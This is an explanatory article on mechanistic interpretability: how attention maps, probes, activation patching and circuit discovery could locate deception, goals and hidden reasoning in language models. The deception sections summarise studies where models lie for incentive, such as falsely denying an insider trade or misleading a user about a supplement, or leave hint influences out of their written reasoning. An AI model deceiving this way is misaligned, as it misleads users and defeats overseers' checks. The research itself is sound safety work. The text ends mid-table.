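# Can layer-by-layer information-flow maps locate deception and goal-directed computation in language models?

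## How a transformer moves information, and what it means to locate a computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. One of its tools, the information-flow map, is a graph or table that scores how much each token, layer or component of a language model contributed to another, or to the output, for a given prediction. Making one takes relatively little compute, because researchers derive it from the model's ordinary operation without intervening on it. These maps are of interest partly for AI safety, since they might show where in the network a model computed a misleading answer, a plan it is following, or a step of reasoning it never writes down.

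Whether an information-flow map can locate deception and goal-directed computation depends partly on how information moves through a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and partly on what it means to locate a computation.

### From a sentence to a prediction

The obvious next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used sentences like this to reverse-engineer GPT-2 small, an early language model that is very small by today's standards. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI), since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple procedure solves it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

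The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. The components in each layer read from it and add their outputs to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of component.

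Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer. At position i, a head compares a "query" vector computed from that position with a "key" vector from every position j up to and including i. The comparison yields weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, and the head adds a weighted mix to the stream:

head output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W)

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and W is a matrix learned in training. The attention weights determine which positions the head takes information from, and W determines what it takes. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, also called feed-forward blocks) work on one position at a time. They apply a nonlinear function to the vector there and add the result back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that heads mainly route and combine information across tokens, while MLP blocks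 often transform it or retrieve facts.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by one more matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because components only ever add to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

final vector = vector of the last token + Σ head outputs + Σ MLP outputs

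The logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", is therefore a sum with one term per component. Many flow maps use this sum. It is not quite exact, because the model also rescales the stream before components read it, and analysts usually treat the rescaling factor as a constant. On IOI sentences, the logit difference in GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and the right name has a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

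Wang and colleagues traced most of this performance to 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and write to the residual stream that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. The S-Inhibition Heads copy this information to the final "to". There it changes the queries of a later group, the Name Mover Heads, so that they attend less to both Johns and mostly to "Mary". The Name Mover Heads then copy "Mary" towards the output.

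The heads pass mainly a pointer to John's position, rather than his name, from the second "John" to the final "to". Wang and colleagues built variant prompts that separated the two signals, and the position signal had the greater effect. An arrow drawn between those two tokens would be correct, but it would be a mistake to read it as "the word John moved here".

### Presence, passage and dependence

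A mark on a map at some layer or head can prompt three different claims. The first is presence, meaning that the activations (the internal vectors) there hold the information. The second is passage, meaning that the information went through there on its way to somewhere else. The third is dependence, meaning that the output would change if what happens there changed. Only dependence is a causal claim, and it is the one needed to say that a model computed a lie in a particular place.

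To show that a layer contains information about some property, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the layer's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusal of a request as an example. If a probe can tell refusals from compliance at some layer, refusal is decodable there, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. An earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations and observing a change in refusals is better evidence, but it covers only the conditions tested and does not rule out other refusal mechanisms.

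A probe can find information in a model's activations that has little effect on the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The researchers broke the activations into learned features and removed selected sets. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, changed 6% of answers. Removing features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed, compared with 1% for random features. Even these more effective features did not simply control whether the model answered honestly. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve.

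*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also reports a mismatch between what probes can decode and what affects the prediction, in image-processing transformers that count objects. Final-layer tokens held the count in easily readable form but had no further effect on the prediction. Swapping middle-layer tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little count information from them.

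A flow map is best suited to recording passage. It shows which vectors a head moved in this run and how much they added to the sum, but not what the model would have done otherwise. For example, the Name Movers are the main direct contributors to the right answer in IOI. Yet when Wang and colleagues disabled all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally do this job took over. A map that attributes the answer mainly to the Name Movers is therefore right about the run it describes, but would be a poor guide to what happens when somebody removes them.

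*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate causal hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. The same rule is a sensible starting point for flow maps.

### What "where" can mean

A layer is the coarsest kind of location, giving little more than a computation's depth in the network. Adding a token position makes the location much more informative. In IOI, for example, the model detects the repeated name at the second "John" and selects the answer at "to". A head or an MLP block is a finer location still. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise working in roughly that order, starting with the whole residual stream at a given layer and position, then narrowing down to components, and finally testing the connections between pairs of them.

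A direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of a vector's entries, is a finer location than a component. Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. But a direction can mislead researchers about where a computation happens. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way the model represents refusal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions that distinguish two prompts but have no effect on the output, because the weights of every later component cancel them out.

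When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a computation can also be located at a particular sentence of that reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. They call a jump of more than 0.3 in that fraction from one sentence to the next a commitment juncture. The first juncture came, on average, between 57% and 67% of the way through the text, depending on the model, but only 16% to 58% of deceptive texts contained one. Finding a juncture also doesn't show which heads or layers were at work when the model wrote that sentence.

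Sometimes researchers cannot find a compact location for a behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a behaviour mechanistically localizable when a method can isolate a compact feature, direction, site or subcomponent, and intervening on it changes the behaviour predictably. This is a stricter requirement than internal representation. They gave models factual questions with and without a hint that invoked an authority, then ran seven analyses to find the mechanism behind the changed answers, but none isolated one. They note that this does not prove that no compact mechanism exists. The computation may be spread across the network, or the methods may be unsuited to finding it.

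### Necessary and sufficient

A behaviour can depend on a component in two ways. The component is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test both with activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. They test necessity by putting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run, and they test whether activations suffice to restore the behaviour by putting those from the normal prompt into an altered run.

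Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both inputs, disrupting A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If either input is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, while disrupting A changes nothing because B still works. The Name Movers and their backups are close to this second case. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small still did well on IOI when they removed any single MLP block except the first, but could not do the task when they removed all the MLP blocks after the first.

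Sufficiency can mislead a search for where a computation originates. A component late in the network receives what earlier layers computed for it, so restoring that component also restores their results. A component that is sufficient to bring back a false answer may therefore only pass on the result of a decisive step several layers earlier.

### Deception, goals and hidden reasoning as contrasts

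Wang and colleagues could analyze IOI this way because they had a number to explain, the logit difference, and a contrasting set of sentences with three unrelated names and no repetition. The choice of contrast determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's will pick out components that handle the person but miss those that encode that the answer should be a country. Deception, goals and hidden reasoning come with no ready-made contrast, so researchers have to construct one for each before they can locate it.

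Here, deception means a misleading output that serves an incentive, as opposed to an error. The output alone seldom shows which it is. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical support. The model may lack the facts, it may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns reward, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief advances. To classify the behavior as strategic, they require functional evidence that the model has an objective, represents that misleading the recipient advances it, and selects outputs on that basis. *AI Deception* (2025) adds that the pattern must persist across contexts, which rules out a one-off mistake that happens to serve an incentive.

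Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, turns the distinction into a test. A model plays a stock trader who either has or has not traded on inside information, and must then report whether it did. Denying a real trade protects the model's gains, while confessing to a trade it never made gains it nothing. If the model scores the false report above the true one only when lying protects its gains, the payoff is probably part of the cause. If it does so in both cases, the model is just unreliable. The test uses the scores rather than the sampled words because random sampling can produce a false statement that the model scored as less likely than the true one.

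Published labels do not always meet this standard. In one of Merrill and Srivastava's five settings, a guide paid per instruction directs someone through a maze, and any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive. A model that misreads the maze would get the same label. Running the same mazes without the payment would help distinguish deception from misreading.

An incentive contrast still doesn't show whether a model is deceiving strategically or giving a conditioned response. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something. A model that gives wrong answers to users named Alice because it was trained to do so is showing a conditioned response instead. They argue that researchers need closely related scenarios that vary what the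 model believes, including what it believes about its audience, to tell the two apart.

A model's computation is goal-directed when the model uses a representation of a later outcome to choose its current output. Behaviour is again incomplete evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may miss a goal through lack of skill, and that an agent with unwanted goals may behave well while that is useful to it. The study therefore scores behaviour and also uses probes for the agent's distance from the goal and its planned actions. A causal test would change only the agent's internal representation of the goal's location, keep its surroundings fixed, and check whether its next move changes to match.

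Hidden reasoning means intermediate steps that affect the answer but don't appear in the text. GPT-2 small does this in a modest sense in IOI, where it detects the repeated name without writing anything about it. For models that do write out their reasoning, the hinted questions of Li and colleagues suggest comparing responses to the same question with and without the hint, and keeping the cases where the answer changes but the written reasoning never mentions the hint. This comparison identifies an unstated influence. To show an unstated step, an experimenter would also have to change the intermediate result inside the model and find that the final answer changes accordingly.

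## Activation patching and circuit discovery as the causal test

Activation patching is the most common way to test whether a model's answer depends on a component, and the usual standard for checking an information-flow map. But patching has its own weaknesses, so when their results differ, the map is not always wrong.

### One experiment, step by step

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through an indirect object identification (IOI) example on GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct answer is "Mary". In the counterfactual prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the correct answer is "John". The metric throughout is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

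1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is positive.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt. The logit difference is now negative.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but at one chosen layer and token position, overwrite the residual stream with the vector saved from the clean run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the first two. If it returns to the clean value, that single vector was enough to restore the answer "Mary". If it stays put, the vector made no difference on its own.

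Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position gives a grid of effects. In the early layers, only the position of the name just before "gave" matters, because the two prompts differ only there. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves directly to the final token. Those layers contain the S-Inhibition Heads, which carry the pointer to the repeated name.

The grid shows where the information about the giver is, but not what the model does with it. Nanda points out that a model could instead copy the giver's name to the final token and detect the repetition there, and the grid would look the same. A single pair of prompts is also noisy. GPT-2 small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John", a third of the total difference in this example. Nanda cancels this bias by also running the experiment with the two prompts swapped.

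### The two directions of patching

Nanda's experiment tests sufficiency, by putting clean activations into a counterfactual run. Researchers call this denoising. The reverse, which tests necessity, is called noising.

Noising and denoising can give quite different pictures of the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, since corrupting any of them stops the model from answering "Prize". Denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects both words, while restoring the head supplies "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" missing.

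The logit difference can also be misleading. In a denoising experiment, the counterfactual run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that damages the model may lower that probability and so improve the logit difference without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately too.

### Isolating a connection

Patching a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. To test one connection, researchers use the fact that each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs:

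input to v = Σᵤ zᵤ

Here zᵤ is the output of an earlier component u. Edge patching replaces the term zᵤ with its counterfactual value z′ᵤ only in the input to v. Path patching generalizes this to a chosen set of paths from a sender to a receiver.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the IOI circuit, working backwards from the output. They first took the logits as the receiver and tested every head as a sender, replacing its output with the value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement could reach the logits only by paths that bypassed other attention heads. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop in the logit difference, and they named these Name Mover Heads. Two other heads caused a large rise when patched. They named these Negative Name Mover Heads because they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

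The second round used the Name Movers' queries as the receiver. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads, had a large effect through those queries. A third round used the S-Inhibition Heads' values as the receiver and led to the heads that detect the repetition at the second "John".

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. In the first, head A affects the output only through head B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

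Path patching takes many runs because each round tests every candidate sender. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discarded the heads that scored low both on a standard pruning measure and on a version of it based on how activations differ between clean and counterfactual prompts. This removed 56% of the search space on average and reduced the computation needed for path patching by 60% to 93%.

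### Assembling a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and whose edges are the connections between them. For GPT-2 small, this graph has about 32,000 edges.

ACDC begins with the whole graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn and replaces each one's activation with the counterfactual value. It then measures the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. An edge e stays out for good if

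D(full model ‖ H without e) − D(full model ‖ H) < τ

where H is the graph that remains at that point and τ is a threshold the researcher picks. A higher threshold gives a smaller and usually less faithful circuit. On sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

To score a finished circuit, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ablate everything outside it and compute

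faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on clean prompts and b′ is its performance on counterfactual ones. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that ACDC needs one forward pass for each candidate edge. This is manageable for GPT-2 small, but the number of passes grows quickly with the model's size and the level of detail. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

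### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of each patch. A gradient gives the rate at which the output measure M changes as an activation a changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full size of the proposed change gives a first-order estimate:

effect of patching a ≈ (a_counterfactual − a_clean) · ∂M/∂a

For noising, the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes record the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position.

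The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly as an activation moves from its clean value to its counterfactual one. Nanda found this reasonable for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the method to edges and compared the estimates with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true size. Ranking edges by these estimates still recovered published circuits about as well as ACDC did, so rough scores can be useful for shortlisting edges.

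Hanna and colleagues address the case where the gradient is near zero at the clean activation although a larger change would matter. Their variant, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input to v), for k = 1, …, m

L is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference. At step k the researchers feed the model the token embeddings e′ + (k/m)(e − e′), where e belongs to the clean prompt and e′ to the counterfactual one. They found that five steps were enough. The averaging also lets them use KL divergence as the loss. Plain attribution patching cannot use it, because the divergence of the unpatched model from itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero.

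Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses an important component. One is saturated attention. If a head already places nearly all its attention on one token, a slight change to its query barely alters the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But replacing the entire query with the counterfactual one might still redirect the head to a different token. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for later steps.

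The other problem is that direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later component, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate puts the indirect reduction at 0.99, the total comes out at 0.01 instead of 0.1. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call the method with both corrections AtP\*.

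| Method | Cost for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | Two forward passes to record the runs, then one for each activation tested |
| Activation patching of every edge in GPT-2 small | About 32,500 forward passes |
| ACDC | One forward pass per candidate edge, in sequence |
| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges together |
| EAP-IG with five steps | Roughly five times the cost of attribution patching |
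| AtP\* | Attribution patching, plus less than two forward passes' worth of computation and one backward pass per layer |

Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by the fast approximate scores, then running full activation patching on the highest-ranked ones. This catches components that scored too high but misses those that scored too low to make the list, so the two failures above matter more than ordinary imprecision.

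### Self-repair

Even exact patching can miss an important component if others make up for its loss, which is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues saw this when they removed the Name Mover Heads and repeated their path patching. They found eight heads that now wrote the answer, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like Name Movers, while the others had behaved quite differently, such as by copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned this redundancy from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

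Self-repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, leaving enough for a patching experiment to detect. The drop of only 5% for the Name Movers shows that the remaining effect may be much smaller.

Redundancy also makes it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. With everything else ablated, the IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still performed similarly when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two logit differences, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. So the circuit left out something that the model can use for the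 task.

The faithfulness score alone did not show which circuit was more complete. A smaller circuit with no Backup or Negative Name Movers came within 0.1 logits of the full model, while the more thorough circuit was 0.46 away. Leaving out heads that work against the right answer can offset leaving out heads that support it. ACDC tends to omit the negative heads when it optimizes the logit difference, and Conmy and colleagues recovered them only by using KL divergence with a very low threshold.

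### Effects that do not add up

Measuring components one by one and keeping the largest contributors can fail when components don't contribute independently. For example, GPT-2 small can still do the indirect object identification (IOI) task with any one of its later MLP blocks removed, but not with all of them removed.

The same problem affects methods that score each edge separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task, using circuits of the same size. In models with 160 million parameters or more, the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while the EAP-IG circuits kept only 2% to 15%. Makou and colleagues note that the highest-scoring edges may not connect into a working route from input to output. EAP-IG's estimates are also approximate, so scoring edges separately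 may not explain the whole gap.

ACDC partly avoids this because it tests each edge in the graph that remains after earlier removals. But its result can then depend on the order of testing. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, ACDC can discard whichever it tests first, and the other then looks essential. Conmy and colleagues found one task on which the order changed the result.

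### The choice of counterfactual

A patching experiment can detect only what differs between its two prompts. For the clean sentence in Nanda's example, "John and Mary … John", several counterfactuals are possible:

- "John and Mary … Mary" changes both the name of the right answer and its place in the sentence.
- "Mary and John … Mary" changes the name but keeps it in second place.
- "Mary and John … John" changes the place but keeps the name.
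- Three unrelated names remove the repetition altogether.

A head that tracks only the position of the right answer would show up with the first and third of these but not the second. A researcher who used only the second might conclude that the head plays no part in the task.

Ablation also requires choosing what to replace activations with. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three different names. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, because every such sentence repeats one. They also tried zeros and got noisy results, possibly because later components rely on a typical non-zero value.

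Replacing activations with zeros sometimes works better than replacing them with counterfactual activations. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly with counterfactual activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that changing the type of ablation can change which discovery method appears best.

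### How stable is a discovered circuit?

Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuit for a task changes when the input changes but the task stays the same. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whose training text is public. The task was to continue a repeated sequence. After seeing A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should produce D. The counterfactual input replaced the repeated words with random ones.

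They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on the training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each model and condition, they generated three independent sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits in all.

In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average only 37% of their combined edges. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38%, so most of the variation came from rerunning the extraction on fresh prompts. The low overlap is therefore not good evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

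The differences in structure also had little effect on function. Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, then added the edges unique to one band's circuit. This improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unreliable. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

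Whole circuits did not always transfer so well. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The asymmetry mostly reversed in the subject–verb experiment, which makes a general difference in mechanism less likely.

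To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule's circuit, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

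The scoring method mattered more than word frequency. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even those the algorithm rejected. Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and compare it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected connections. For the connections common to all five conditions in the largest model, accuracy was about 12% with edge-level evaluation and about 97% with source-level evaluation. A circuit that looks almost complete under source-level evaluation may therefore depend heavily on connections outside it.

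### Different circuits, one mechanism

A defender of circuit analysis could accept these findings and still argue that the underlying computation is stable. If a model has several interchangeable routes for the same signal, ACDC may keep a different one each time. Results from the copying task support this argument. Language models are known to copy with pairs of attention heads. One head records what the previous token was, and the other uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads that attended in this copying pattern were in the part of the circuit common to every condition.

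This is a good answer to the charge that unstable circuits are meaningless, but it is less precise about location. Certain kinds of head consistently do the copying, but a single extraction can't establish which of the many possible edges carry the signal. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions and keeping the edges that most of them select. Their own circuits also include or exclude each edge for all token positions at once, so they could have missed two bands using the same edge at different positions.

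The reply also needs evidence each time someone uses it. Copying has one mechanism by design, but nobody knows in advance whether a model that lies for gain and a model trained to give wrong answers to certain users share a mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts would be much better evidence than comparing their edges, because different edges would not show that the mechanisms differ.

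### What a patching result licenses

A patching result supports a claim about one contrast, one kind of intervention and one distribution of inputs. For the Name Movers, the claim would be that on IOI sentences from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, replacing these heads' direct contribution to the logits with its value from a three-name sentence greatly lowers the preference for the right name. Removing the heads is a different intervention, and it had a much smaller effect of 5%.

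Wang and colleagues also tested prompts outside the original distribution by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The original experiments could not have revealed this because none of their prompts repeated both names.

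## Following attention from token to token across layers

The simplest information-flow maps use only attention weights, which the model computes on every run anyway. These weights are easy to misread, because an attention head in layer 8 takes its input from the residual stream at each position, not directly from the words. By then, the stream at "store" also holds whatever the seven earlier layers moved there from other words. A large weight on "store" shows that the head took much of its input from that position, but not that the word itself mattered.

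Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly attention weights stop reflecting the importance of words across layers. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, given openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They blanked out each input token in turn and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the first layer, ranking the tokens by attention weight gave a similar order to ranking them by this change, with an average rank correlation of 0.69 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). In layers 2 to 5, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.20.

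### Rollout and maximum flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both begin by averaging each layer's attention matrix W over its heads, then averaging the result with the identity matrix I:

A = ½W + ½I

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward. Giving it half the weight is an assumption, since its real share depends on the sizes of the vectors.

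Attention rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers:

rollout = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Each entry in the attention rollout matrix is found by multiplying the weights along each route from one input token to one final position, then adding the results for all the routes. Attention flow treats the same weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and finds the most that could flow from the token to the position.

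Take two tokens and two identical layers. Token 2 attends 0.8 to token 1 and 0.2 to itself, while token 1 can attend only to itself. After averaging with the identity, token 2 takes 0.4 from token 1 and 0.6 from itself in each layer. Three routes lead to the final position of token 2:

| Route | Weights | Product (rollout) | Smallest weight (flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1, crossing over in layer 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
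| From token 1, crossing over in layer 2 | 1, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| From token 2, staying in place | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

Rollout gives token 1 a score of 0.64 and token 2 a score of 0.36, while maximum flow gives 0.8 and 0.6. Rollout treats a weight as the proportion that passes, so every step dilutes the signal and the scores sum to 1. Flow treats a weight as an upper limit, so a signal of 0.6 that passes through one connection of weight 0.6 can pass through a second without shrinking. It also computes each token's score separately, with the network's full capacity available each time, which is why the scores sum to more than 1. The residual connection has a large effect here, since multiplying the raw attention matrices without it would give 0.96 and 0.04.

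Solving for both tokens at once doesn't determine how much each contributes. In this example the total flow would be 1.0, but token 1 could supply anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 of it. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) found in *Generalized Attention Flow* that multiple optimal solutions are common in practice, and they added a term to the optimization that selects one.

In Abnar and Zuidema's model, rollout and flow correlated far more strongly with the blank-out results than raw attention did. At the last layer, the correlations were 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for raw attention. The improvement was much smaller in DistilBERT, a compact pre-trained model, on a sentiment task. For that test, the researchers compared the scores with input gradients instead, and all three methods had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.14 at the last layer.

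### Three repairs

A head can put most of its attention on a token and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if the vector it takes from that token is tiny.

Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed, in 2020, to measure the size of what actually arrives. In the notation used earlier for a head's output, the contribution of position j to position i becomes

cᵢⱼ = ‖ Σ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W) ‖, summed over the heads in the layer

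A 2021 version also includes the residual connection and the rescaling of the stream.

Size can also mislead, because vectors may cancel. Suppose three tokens add the vectors (0, 5), (0, −5) and (3, 0) to a position. The output is (3, 0), which equals the third token's vector, even though that vector is the smallest. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduces ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), which instead scores each vector by its closeness to the output. A vector gets no credit if its distance from the output is greater than the output's length, so the third token gets all the credit here. ALTI measures distance by adding up the absolute differences in each dimension. Squaring them, as in the usual formula for length, would let a few dimensions with unusually large values dominate.

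Both repairs cover only the attention heads, not the MLP block that follows. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced value zeroing to cover the whole layer. They set token j's value vector to zero in every head, recompute the layer's output at position i, and measure how much its direction changes. The attention weights stay the same because the queries and keys don't change.

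Value zeroing is a small intervention, so it isn't strictly an information-flow map in the sense used here. It is a much more limited test than activation patching, because it shows only that one layer's output depends on a token, whereas patching lets the change run through to the answer. Mohebbi and colleagues still use rollout to get from single layers to the whole model, multiplying the layer scores together, as does ALTI. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) state in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* that this step assumes each vector is a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below, with weights that sum to 1. A layer that transforms its inputs nonlinearly doesn't satisfy this assumption.

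### Early checks against deleting tokens

Researchers first compared these scores mainly on BERT and similar encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, including later ones.

Ferrando and colleagues (2022) deleted the highest-scoring tokens in steps, up to half the text, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. For BERT on short film reviews, the average fall was 0.317 with ALTI and 0.074 with attention rollout. To isolate the effect of the new distance-based layer scores, they compared them with scores based on vector size, combining both kinds by rollout. On the same reviews, the average fall was 0.300 with the distance-based scores and 0.134 with the scores based on vector size.

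Mohebbi and colleagues used a different test and got weaker results for ALTI. They took sentences from the BLiMP grammar benchmark in which one word decides whether another is singular or plural, as in "The pictures of Martha [do/does] not disgust Anne". BERT had to choose the right form for the hidden word. The researchers blanked out each of the other tokens in turn, recorded the drop in the probability of the right form, and correlated these drops with each method's scores. They did this for BERT as released and after further training on this task.

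| Layer scores, combined by rollout | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
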